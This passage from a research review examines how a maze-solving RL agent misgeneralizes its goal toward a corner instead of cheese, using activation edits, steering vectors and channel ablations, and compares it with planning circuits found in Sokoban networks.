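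Grietzer and Turner suggest a utility function that might explain the two stronger effects. The agent would receive value on every turn, with more the nearer it is to the corner, plus a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would discount future value and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubt this model would pass a detailed check, but they didn't do one.

### Shards

They prefer to describe the agent in terms of shards. In shard theory, the view of learning that Turner's team set out to test, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes stronger in situations like those where it led to reward. In training, a move clearly towards the cheese was almost always a move towards cheese that was near both the agent and the corner. A shard that favours the cheese should therefore be strongest when the cheese is near both, and weaken gradually as either distance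 grows. When it is weak, other shards, such as one that favours the corner, determine where the agent goes. Mini and colleagues describe the same pattern as the pursuit of several context-dependent goals.

Shard theory fits the two well-supported effects. Before the project began, Turner also used it to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after controlling for path length. This prediction is more distinctive, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

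A defender of the correlation account could accept nearly all of this. Nearness to the cheese and nearness to the corner are features that went with reward in training, and the regression describes how the agent's choice depends on them. We can usually predict which way the agent will turn in a new maze from the three distances, but not from "it learned the wrong goal". But the distances don't explain how the agent then finds its way around the walls. The goal description is useful for that part of the run, because "it is going to the cheese" predicts a whole series of turns in a few words, provided that the agent doesn't change course.

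The agent may well change course partway through a maze. Grietzer and Turner suspect that its priorities shift as it moves, so that it might prefer the cheese from one square and the corner from another. In one maze they published, an agent only three squares north of the cheese heads for the top right. Data on a single decision per maze can't show how often the agent changes course.

### Did going to the corner maximize reward?

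Turner argues that the $n=5$ network does not fit a common view of training, in which training selects the policies that get the most reward and inductive bias only breaks ties among them. The view does fit $n=1$, where an agent that always goes to the top-right square gets every reward. But when $n=5$, an agent that only goes to the top-right 5 × 5 region will often miss the cheese once it is there. Seeking the cheese would earn more, so under this view training should have produced a pure cheese-seeker. Instead it produced an agent with several goals, some of which would not maximize reward on their own.

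One reader asked whether anyone holds this view. The reader argued that if inductive bias only broke ties, training would almost always produce a network that had memorized its training data, which nobody predicts.

Langosco and colleagues, at least, did not hold the strong version. They allow that a proxy can be imperfect and expect inductive bias to mostly determine whether an agent learns it. But they call it "somewhat surprising" that agents kept using the corner after it had become an imperfect proxy, which suggests they had expected reward to matter more.

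Turner's argument also proves less than it seems to. The trained agent reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its policy as a whole came close to maximizing reward. "Go towards the corner, and take the cheese when it is near" would earn almost as much in training as "go to the cheese", so training was still underspecified, as it was in CoinRun. The $n=5$ network does rule out the assumption that every candidate was a simple goal that would have earned full reward by itself.

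### Forecasts made before the results

Before the team published its findings, Turner (TurnTrout) described the network in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to predict how it would behave. This was a good test of how much people could infer from the training set-up alone, though only a handful answered in detail and one of them had already talked to the team about the results.

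The table shows one respondent's probability, for each distance, that the agent is more likely to take the cheese when that distance is shorter and the others are held fixed.

| Distance | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 73% | Confirmed |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 70% | Weak support |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | Confirmed |
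| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 92% | Opposite sign |
| Decision square to top-right 5 × 5 region, straight line | 40% | Opposite sign |

The most confident forecast was wrong, although the last two results are less certain than the others because the distances overlap. The number of steps to the cheese matters, and Grietzer and Turner found that the chance of reaching it changes fairly smoothly with distance. Another respondent had expected only straight-line distance to matter, with a sharp drop in cheese-seeking perhaps five squares away.

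Turner also asked whether the network would have a single objective that it plans over, several goals that depend on context, or "something else weirder". Of the five people who gave a probability for a single objective, four put it at 10% or less and one at 80%. The four were closer, since no single objective fits the agent's behaviour. Three of the five thought "something else weirder" more likely than several goals, though one of them wrote that the probability of several goals "depends on your definition". The results don't clearly support one of these two options over the other.

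### Would a stronger agent just find the cheese?

A reader commenting on Grietzer and Turner's post objected that this network is too weak for us to learn much from it about more capable agents. The reader predicted that as performance improves, "it is trying to get the cheese" will become both the simplest and the most accurate description. They proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses that model's internal state to choose actions. They gave a 50% chance that a Dreamer agent would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and about a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%.

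Turner replied that the network is already strong enough for its task. It gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Ulisse Mini retrained the network and saw similar behaviour. Even the $n=15$ agent sometimes goes to the corner. Turner expected a Dreamer agent to learn faster but still miss the cheese sometimes, and would be "somewhat surprised" if it got the cheese more than 90% of the time.

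The objection is more plausible for some of the 15 networks than for others. With $n=1$, the cheese was always in the corner, so even a more capable agent couldn't tell which of the two was being rewarded. With $n=5$, the cheese was often away from the corner, and an agent that learns to predict its rewards has good reason to associate them with the cheese. It might then look for cheese anywhere in the maze, but nothing in training requires it to, since cheese never appeared far from the corner. The reader also suggested scattering 25 possible cheese squares across the maze during training, and Turner agreed that this might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. That improvement would come from changing the training data rather than from making the agent more capable.

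Nobody appears to have published the Dreamer experiment. The closest later test is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilds the task with fixed-size mazes and the cheese usually in the top-left corner. It changes the method for choosing training levels and uses ordinary agents that don't learn a model of the maze. The new method reduces misgeneralization but doesn't always eliminate it.

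## Editing the cheese location inside the maze network

Statistics on the maze agent's choices predict fairly well which way it will turn, but they don't show what inside the network causes the turn. To find out, Mini and colleagues edited activations in the $n=5$ network while it ran, at a 128-channel layer about halfway through. All information from the picture that affects the agent's actions has to pass through this layer's 32,768 activations.

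### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer looked through the channels one at a time and noticed that channel 55 had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive activations moved with it. Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report that this made the agent slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

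The team inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that follow the cheese in this way. That would explain why the agent's behavior changed so little without channel 55, since ten other channels still recorded where the cheese was.

The existence of these channels doesn't favour either the goal account or the correlation account, because under both, a network that got all its reward from cheese should detect cheese. A network can also compute something that doesn't influence its actions.

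### Swapping activations between mazes

The team hypothesized that the eleven channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position. They tested this with causal scrubbing. If part of a network matters only because of one property of the input, randomizing the other properties for that part should leave the behaviour unchanged.

The researchers ran the network on a maze B and saved the activations of the eleven channels. They then ran it on a maze A with different walls, overwrote those channels with the saved values and left the other 117 alone. They call this swap resampling. If the hypothesis is right and the cheese is at the same place in both pictures, the agent should behave in A as it did before the swap. If B's cheese is somewhere else, the agent should behave as though A's cheese had moved there.

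Across 200 mazes, resampling the eleven channels changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference is much too large to be chance, so the channels influence the agent through information about the cheese's position. They also carry other information, since the second figure would otherwise be zero.

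Many swaps shouldn't change the action even if the hypothesis is exactly right, which may help explain why the figure is only 40%. The new position may lie along the same branch as the old one, or the agent may already have been heading for the corner and continue there after the swap. The real cheese also remains in the input image, and some of the other 117 channels may respond to it.

In the examples Mini and colleagues show, the agent tends to go to the new position when that position is near the top-right corner and to ignore it when it is far from the corner. When they took activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right. The false cheese therefore seems to attract the agent under roughly the same conditions as real cheese does.

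A second test gave weaker support. The researchers measured the average change in action probabilities from resampling, over every free square in 30 mazes. For comparison, they did the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

| Average change in action probabilities | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

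As the hypothesis predicts, the position of the cheese changes the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels but not the effect of swapping the others. But about 70% of the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels remains when the cheese is in the same place. This remaining effect is also larger than that of swapping random channels, about which the team had made no claim. Turner found these results a bit weaker than expected from the hypothesis.

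There are two partial explanations. First, the team may have picked channels that strongly affect the agent's behavior in general, not only through the cheese's position. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere. Resampling channel 52, which the team chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. Second, averaging over squares hides the changes that matter most. In a maze with 200 free squares, a complete reversal at one junction moves the average by only 0.5%, although it can decide where the agent ends up. The test at the decision square avoids this problem, but its 11% result also suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, perhaps information about nearby walls.

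### Setting a single activation

If these channels steer the agent by recording a position, writing a false position into them should redirect it. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step and let the network compute the rest as usual. The channel's 16 × 16 grid covers the 25 × 25 game grid, so one activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide. The agent often went to that patch, even when the real cheese was visible elsewhere.

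In normal play, channel 55 reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese. The researchers chose a much higher value for the edit because it worked better, and they tuned it by hand on a single maze. A similar edit to channel 88 had much the same effect, but channel 42 seemed to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

The agent also often ignored the edit. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed, without running the numbers, that editing about eleven activations would bring the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%.

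The team later measured this more carefully with what they call the normalized path probability. If the direct path from the start to a square has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the agent's probability of making the right move at step $i$, the score for that square is

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}.$$

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Suppose a square is four steps away and the probabilities of the correct moves are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The chance of walking straight there is their product, 0.29, and the score is the fourth root of that, 0.73. If an edit raises the 0.4 to 0.8, the chance doubles to 0.58, but the score rises only to 0.87.

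Taking the root lets us compare near squares with distant ones, but it makes large differences look small. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score over all reachable squares was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They call this a slight improvement. But on a ten-step path, the chance of walking straight to the square is 1.3% at a score of 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695, twice as high. Both chances are low partly because a run with even one wasted step counts as a failure, even if the agent then reaches the square.

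The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements to reduce noise, so the scores don't reflect how well an edit works when the maze also contains real cheese. For comparison, they put real cheese on each target square and left the network unedited. This was more effective than any of the edits, and the team concluded that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found. Since all the network's information about the maze passes through this layer, the missing information must be in the other 117 channels. The edit may also only crudely imitate the effect of cheese on the eleven channels, because it changes a single point in each.

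The agent was harder to steer towards squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When the team edited the seven most effective channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 for squares on that path to less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The unedited agent also rarely visits those distant squares, which explains some of this decline. At every distance, the average score was higher with the edit than without it.

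These results count against the simplest version of the goal account, in which the agent learned only to go to the corner. Such an agent might still use the cheese as a clue to where the corner is, since the two were always close together in training. But in that case, as Mini and colleagues point out, contradictory positions in different channels could have badly damaged its ability to navigate. Instead, the agent went competently to the false position.

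The goal account does better if the cheese is one of several goals. It then predicts that the agent will find a route through the walls to the false position, just as it does to real cheese. The general correlation account predicts only some change in the agent's actions. A more specific version, in which the agent steps towards the recorded position, predicts that it will get stuck behind walls, and the successful edits count against that. Neither account predicts so many failures far from the corner. To expect those, we need the behavioural finding that the agent is less likely to go for cheese that is farther from the corner.

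### Subtracting the cheese

The eleven channels were not the team's first discovery. They had started with a simpler edit that changes all 128 channels at once. Let $\mathrm{Activ}(m,x_c,x_a)$ stand for the 32,768 activations when the maze is $m$, the cheese is at $x_c$ and the agent is at $x_a$. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes while the agent is on its starting square $x_0$:

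$$v=\mathrm{Activ}(m,x_c,x_0)-\mathrm{Activ}(m,\varnothing,x_0),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese in the maze. At every step of a run, the researchers then replaced the current activations with

$$\mathrm{Activ}(m,x_c,x_a)+\alpha v.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha=+1$ adds it.

On the starting square, subtracting $v$ leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the agent must act as if there were none. Once the agent has moved, the subtraction no longer cancels exactly, but it still reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector does something more specific than disturb the network.

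Adding the vector had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze did nothing in another maze where the cheese was somewhere else. Both results count against the team's initial idea that they might have found a general motivation to seek cheese. If they had, adding the vector should have made the agent seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should have worked in any other.

Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then remove that detection, while adding it would signal cheese where the network had already detected some. If so, a vector should transfer to a different maze where the cheese is in about the same position. The team found that it did, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as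 removing the cheese from the picture. In a few others the behaviour differed, so Mini and colleagues call this interpretation an important but incomplete approximation.

The median probability of the agent going for the cheese was 0.81 before the vector was added, so half of the mazes started below that level, and many had plenty of room for an increase. The agent's high starting probability therefore does not fully explain why adding the vector failed.

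In *Maze-solving agents*, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the subtraction would work on at least seven of the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on 12. Network 2 was ambiguous because it rarely goes towards cheese, and network 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract. In the one maze that Turner mentions, adding the vector did make network 6 seek the cheese more. Addition may therefore fail only in some networks.

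A reader of the team's first post proposed using the subtraction to find where planning begins in the network. The reader argued that it should work at every layer that is still mostly decoding the picture and stop working once the agent has started to plan its moves. Turner had tried all the available layers and recalled that only this one gave good results, but had not rechecked. That recollection can't be right for the first convolution, which only adds up weighted pixels, so subtracting the cheese's contribution there is the same as painting over the cheese. A careful test at each layer would be useful because it could show how far into the network a simple subtraction can still erase the cheese.

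### The top-right vector

Grietzer had also noticed that the agent goes to the top right more readily when an open path leads all the way to the corner of the grid. Turner used this to make a second vector. With the agent on its starting square, Turner compared a normal maze with a copy in which the highest reachable square on the right was higher up. The top-right vector consists of the activations for the altered maze minus those for the original. (The main text of the paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but the appendix gives this order, which matches the effect.)

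Adding the top-right vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, including in mazes where it normally stops well short. Larger multiples sometimes strengthened the effect and sometimes made little difference, but very large ones ruined the agent's behaviour. Subtracting the vector had little effect. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner, so the two edits didn't interfere with each other.

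Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector worked in many mazes other than the one it came from, but vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the agent to the central parts of large ones. The game places small mazes in the middle of the picture and fills the rest with walls, so the top-right square of a small maze is close to the centre of the picture. This suggests that the vector represents something more like a location than a general desire to reach the corner. The agent may have been heading for the place where the path in the small maze led.

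A reader of Turner's post proposed that the vector changes how the network perceives the world, but not what it values. Perhaps the agent values both cheese and being far up and to the right. If an edit makes it behave as though an open path led to the top-right corner, going there becomes the better option under the same values.

This would explain why only addition works. Adding the vector creates the appearance of a path where there is none, but subtracting it has nothing to remove if the network hadn't detected a path. If the vector measured how strongly the agent is drawn to the corner, subtracting it should make the agent less likely to go there. Another commenter drew the same distinction and suggested trying the edit at a later layer, where the network may have turned the information about paths into an attraction to the corner.

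The argument isn't conclusive, because one-sided effects are common in networks of this kind. After many of its layers, the network replaces every negative number with zero, so subtracting more from a number that is already negative has no effect, whatever the number represents. Still, both the cheese vector and the top-right vector work only in the direction that changes what appears to be in the maze. This is easy to explain if the vectors affect perception, but would be a coincidence if they affected the strength of a desire.

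### Part of a motivation or a record of where the cheese is?

Mini and colleagues describe their results as the first internal goal representations that anyone has pinpointed in a trained policy network. "Internal goal representation" can mean either a representation of the cheese's position, since the cheese is the goal of the game, or whatever makes reaching the cheese a goal for the agent.

A reader of the forum post asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about the cheese's location rather than its motivation.

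Mini and colleagues answered first that the cheese-tracking channels don't all do the same job. Channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start computations that encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, so each is a "perceptual gate" to a separate computation. Second, they defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place in the maze, a place that tracks the cheese if there is any. Changing channel 55 changes that place, so by this definition the channel is part of the motivation. They added that any motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own.

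That last remark is correct, but the definition makes the question too easy because it could include everything between the picture and the action, down to the first filter that responds to yellow. If someone gives a courier the wrong address, the parcel goes to the wrong house, but the courier's reasons for delivering it don't change. We would like to distinguish between wrong information and changed reasons in the maze agent too.

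Both interpretations predict that a false position in channel 55 will redirect the agent, so the successes don't help us decide between them. The failures are more informative. If the channel only records a position, the agent should go to a false position about as often as to real cheese in the same place. If the size of the activation determines how strongly the agent is drawn there, a large enough value should bring it to places where it would ignore real cheese.

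The first prediction is closer to the results. The edited activation was about nine times its usual size, yet real cheese still attracted the agent more effectively. But if the channel only records position, it is unclear why +5.5 worked better than 0.6. Later layers may give more weight to larger activations, in which case the channel affects both where the agent goes and how strongly it is drawn there. Or one channel may need a large value to make up for the ten others, which don't indicate cheese at the false position.

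The channel's place in the network also suggests that it records the cheese's position. Convolutions pass information only between neighbouring positions. By this layer, cheese in the middle of the picture can have affected at most 100 of the 256 positions in a channel, and cheese in a corner only 25. In a large maze, no activation in this layer can depend on both the cheese and a distant corner, so the network must weigh one against the other in later layers. Other researchers have found channels in the late layers of the same network that correspond to directions of movement.

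In the same discussion, the reader suggested a practical way to distinguish beliefs from values. Changing what an agent believes can redirect it in a simple maze, but if a capable agent makes complicated plans, it would be hard to know which false belief would make it put the red balls in the blue basket. The reader would use the word "values" only for parts that someone could edit to produce such behaviour reliably. The team agreed that their method probably wouldn't work to control advanced systems, and said they were more interested in learning how motivations are structured.

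*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, looks for similar channels in an agent with several targets. The agent plays the Procgen game Heist, where it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open the locks on the way to a gem. Its network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels, so no target had dedicated channels like the maze network's cheese channels.

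In a cross-shaped maze without locks and with one object in each arm, the Heist agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time and could still navigate. The edit was the same at every position, so it didn't encode a new location for any object. It therefore looks more like a change to the agent's motivation than anything in the maze experiments does.

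But the belief interpretation is possible here too. Large regions of negative activations mark places the agent has yet to visit, and these activations rise towards zero as it collects the keys. The researchers think adding a constant makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. The agent may still be following the order it learned in training, but from the wrong point.

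The Heist researchers also warn that most of their edits to a single position needed values above the 99.9th percentile of what the channel normally produces. Such edits may exploit the structure of the network's weights without engaging the mechanism it normally uses. The researchers put more trust in an edit that stayed within the normal range. They set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The +5.5 edit to channel 55 may have the same problem as the single-position edits. This is less of a concern for the resampling test, because the network produced every value in it for a real maze, although the combination of values from two mazes may still be unusual.

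## From location to direction: ablations late in the maze network

The cheese-tracking channels halfway through the maze network indicate a location, but the network outputs probabilities for moves, so it must convert locations into directions somewhere in between. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a participant in ARENA, an AI alignment training programme, looked for those directions in the last convolutional layer of the same $n=5$ network.

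### Channels for "up" and "right"

The author made two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the agent has to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Activations that are the same in both mazes can't encode this difference, so the author looked for parts of the network whose activations changed a lot, and channel 121 stood out. Its high values occur only around the mouse, so the author summed the whole channel. Across the two mazes and their rotations, the sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two cases where the route to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

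The author then collected decision squares in random 25 × 25 mazes where the sum was above 30, and compared the agent's most likely move with the routes to the cheese and the corner. The cheese was in its training region in 1,000 cases and elsewhere in another 1,000.

| Cheese position | Agent's most likely move | Up leads to the cheese | Up leads to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | Up | 99.5% | 0.2% |
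| Training region | Another direction | 0% | 0.3% |
| Elsewhere | Up | 34.7% | 60.4% |
| Elsewhere | Another direction | 4.4% | 0.5% |

When the cheese is in its training region, a high value in channel 121 almost always means that the cheese is up, even though the corner lies in a different direction from these squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the corner is up in about 61% of the cases with a high value, but the agent still goes up in about 95% of them. The layers after channel 121 therefore seem to work as they did in training, but the channel's relation to the cheese has changed.

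The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. As the author notes, decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in its training region, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

Channel 73 does the same for "right". Its numbers are so similar that the author checked three times for a mistake. When the cheese was elsewhere, going right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 67%, and the agent went right in 98%. The author labels eight more channels with directions such as "down" or "up or left", but these labels come only from the original pair of mazes. Only channels 121 and 73 were tested on random mazes.

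The maze generator may have helped produce such tidy channels. It leaves certain squares open in every maze and always puts walls on certain others, so on many squares the agent can only move up or down, or only left or right. The author wonders whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "up" channel.

### Zeroing channel 121

If channel 121 makes the agent go up, setting it to zero should help when the cheese is at the bottom right, because the agent then rarely needs to go up. The test used 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares, because the agent almost never finds cheese at the bottom right of a 25 × 25 maze. The original agent found the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the agent with channel 121 set to zero found it in 52%.

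Channel 121 clearly affects where the agent ends up. When it was ablated, 15.7% of the mazes changed from failure to success and only 3.5% from success to failure. If the ablation did nothing, the randomness in the agent's moves would still change some outcomes, but about equally in both directions.

It is less clear that the effect comes from removing "up" in particular. An agent that settles near the top-right corner never finds cheese at the bottom right, so any damage that makes it wander more could raise its success rate. The post does not report two experiments that would test this explanation. One is to zero a different channel of similar importance. The other is to put the cheese at the top left, where losing channel 121 should make the agent do worse.

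The improvement is also modest, and the author found that the information is spread over many channels. Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes changed the action probabilities a lot, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. The author doesn't put much weight on that result, because zero is a normal value for some channels and not for others. Channels 121 and 21 are often close to zero, but channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state that no maze produces.

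### How far the cheese's influence reaches

Another researcher studied the same network in 15 × 15 mazes with all the walls removed. With no cheese, an agent trying to reach the top-right corner should head there from everywhere, and so should an agent with a bias towards "up" and "right". This agent did so only near the edges and corners. In the middle, its preferred directions looked arbitrary.

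This is only weak evidence against both simple descriptions, because a maze without walls is very unlike anything in training. The agent may find its way to the corner by following corridors. If so, removing the walls took away the information it needed to navigate.

The researcher then placed cheese in each corner and near the centre. The cheese changed the agent's preferred moves nearby but had little effect farther away. To test whether the later layers still registered distant cheese, the researcher trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes detected whether the maze contained cheese almost perfectly in most layers, and with 90% accuracy at the actor's output. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy.

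The network therefore detects distant cheese, but the cheese mostly doesn't affect its actions. To find where in the network distance starts to matter, the researcher put cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away along the diagonal, and measured how much the cheese changed each layer's activations. In early layers, the change was about equally small at every distance. It began to vary with distance in the last third of the convolutional layers. It varied most in the fully connected layer after them, where it mostly disappeared once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

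That radius probably doesn't apply to ordinary mazes. Cheese attracts this agent least in the bottom left, so the radius may be larger near the top right. The fully connected layer also feeds the critic, so some of the layer's response to nearby cheese may be used to estimate value rather than to choose moves. The researcher didn't intervene on activations to find out which changes affect the agent's moves. The experiment also can't separate the effect of straight-line distance from that of path length, because the two are nearly the same without walls.

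### From the cheese to a move

Together, these studies suggest that the network turns the picture into a move in three steps. Channels in the middle encode where the cheese is. Later channels respond when a certain direction leads to the cheese or the corner. The final layers add up these responses, and the network usually moves in the direction with the largest total. The last two steps were proposed in the ARENA work, and a reader pointed out that they are basically the shard-theory picture. Some of the steps have stronger evidence than others.

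| Step | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The middle channels record the cheese's position and affect the agent's route | Swapping and editing these channels redirects the agent | Which other channels carry the same information |
| The direction channels get the cheese's position from the middle channels | The order of the layers makes this plausible | Whether a false position in channel 55 changes channels 121 and 73 |
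| The direction channels affect the move | Zeroing channel 121 changes how often the agent finds the cheese | Channel 73 and the others, and the controls for channel 121 |
| The final layers add up competing directions | The agent usually goes up when channel 121 is high, but not always | How much weight each channel has, and whether "up" and "right" compete on the same square |

Researchers could test the second step by writing a false cheese position into channel 55 while holding the direction channels at their unedited values. If the agent then ignored the false cheese, the edit must normally affect its behavior through those channels.

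The biggest gap is in explaining why the agent goes to the top-right corner. The author reduces this to the question of why the direction channels respond to the path there, and offers only what he or she calls a wild guess that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and training ended before the earlier habit disappeared. Examining saved copies of the network from different points in training would show whether this is right.

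Any agent that can only move in four directions has to turn its target into a direction eventually, so we should expect a channel for "up" whether the agent has a directional bias or a navigational target. The two descriptions differ in when that channel should respond. In all 2,000 cases in the table for channel 121, going up led to the cheese or the corner, and never to a dead end or back to the start. Geometry explains part of this, since the agent starts at the bottom left and the route back rarely leads up. Still, a constant preference for "up" would not depend on the walls in this way. The maze agent therefore looks much more like an agent with navigational targets than the CoinRun agent does.

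However, the direction channels have high values only around the mouse. They show which way the agent will go next, but they aren't evidence that the network has computed the rest of the route.

### Networks that represent a whole route

Researchers have found whole routes in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are recurrent, so they carry activations over from one move to the next. They run through their three convolutional layers three times before each move. Nobody gave them a model of the game or a search procedure.

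Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a model-free agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. A probe that saw only the 32 activations at a square in one layer did far better than one that saw the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

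To test whether the agent acts on these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the direction in activation space that the probe associates with label $k$, they replaced the activations with

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

The intervention added the label "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. With vectors from untrained probes, the figures were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%, respectively.

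Those tests used handmade levels, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on hard levels from a standard collection. The probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action accordingly in 49% of cases on average. This rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Edits to the agent's own predicted path worked in only 7% of cases on average.

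Some of the failures are evidence for the goal account. The agent tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on it, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A list of learned responses could produce this behaviour, but "it is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" is a much shorter way to predict it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then identified much of the mechanism. Individual "path channels" mark the squares from which a box will move in a certain direction. Filters extend these paths one square at a time, obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, and competing paths suppress each other until one wins. The ablations here were better controlled than the one in the maze network. They erased only what a channel had stored from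 earlier steps and let the network recompute the rest from the current picture, which kept the values closer to normal. Ablating 59 path channels this way lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Ablating 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. This claim is stronger than that of the 2024 paper, in which the researchers found no sign that the network compares the values of different plans, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The new evidence for such a comparison is that stronger paths suppress weaker ones. But a path's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network usually takes short routes because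 they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Connecting first is a proxy for being shortest, so the question of whether the agent learned a goal or a correlated feature also applies to the planner.

Du and Chung (2026) also partially checked the Sokoban findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the paper's 11 main findings, but it missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. The agents' underlying models may have seen the paper during training, so this is weaker support than a fully independent replication.

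None of these Sokoban experiments separates the intended objective from a proxy. They show what pursuing a goal can look like inside a network, but not that the maze agent or the CoinRun agent works this way. The maze network isn't recurrent, which makes it harder to implement a plan that gradually improves but doesn't rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence.

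### When a goal is more than shorthand

Some philosophers doubt that internal evidence can ever settle what an agent's goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They also argue that a goal depends partly on the environment, so a mouse can be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

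The experiment shows that there is no universal code for goals, but the maze and Sokoban studies don't depend on one, because they look for representations inside a single network and check them against that network's behaviour. Finding that the mouse represents only "something yellow" would be useful, because we could then predict what the mouse will do when the cheese is another colour.

"Goal" would be more than shorthand if it referred to something in the network that we could find and change. If many direction signals depend on one representation of a target, changing that representation should change all of them together, so that the agent takes a suitable new route from any square, including squares where it has never been rewarded for doing so. If each signal instead has its own triggers, "the agent's goal" is only a convenient summary of them. The case for a goal would be stronger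 still if the network predicted where a route leads and dropped routes that don't reach the target, as the Sokoban network seems to do.

Decoding an agent's internal map would also help show whether it has a different goal or a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decoded a rough map from the activations of a language model moving through a grid. The map included where the model took itself and the goal to be, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. The same method could show whether the maze agent heads for the corner while its later layers still represent the cheese correctly. The probes in the empty mazes suggest that those layers at least register the cheese's presence.

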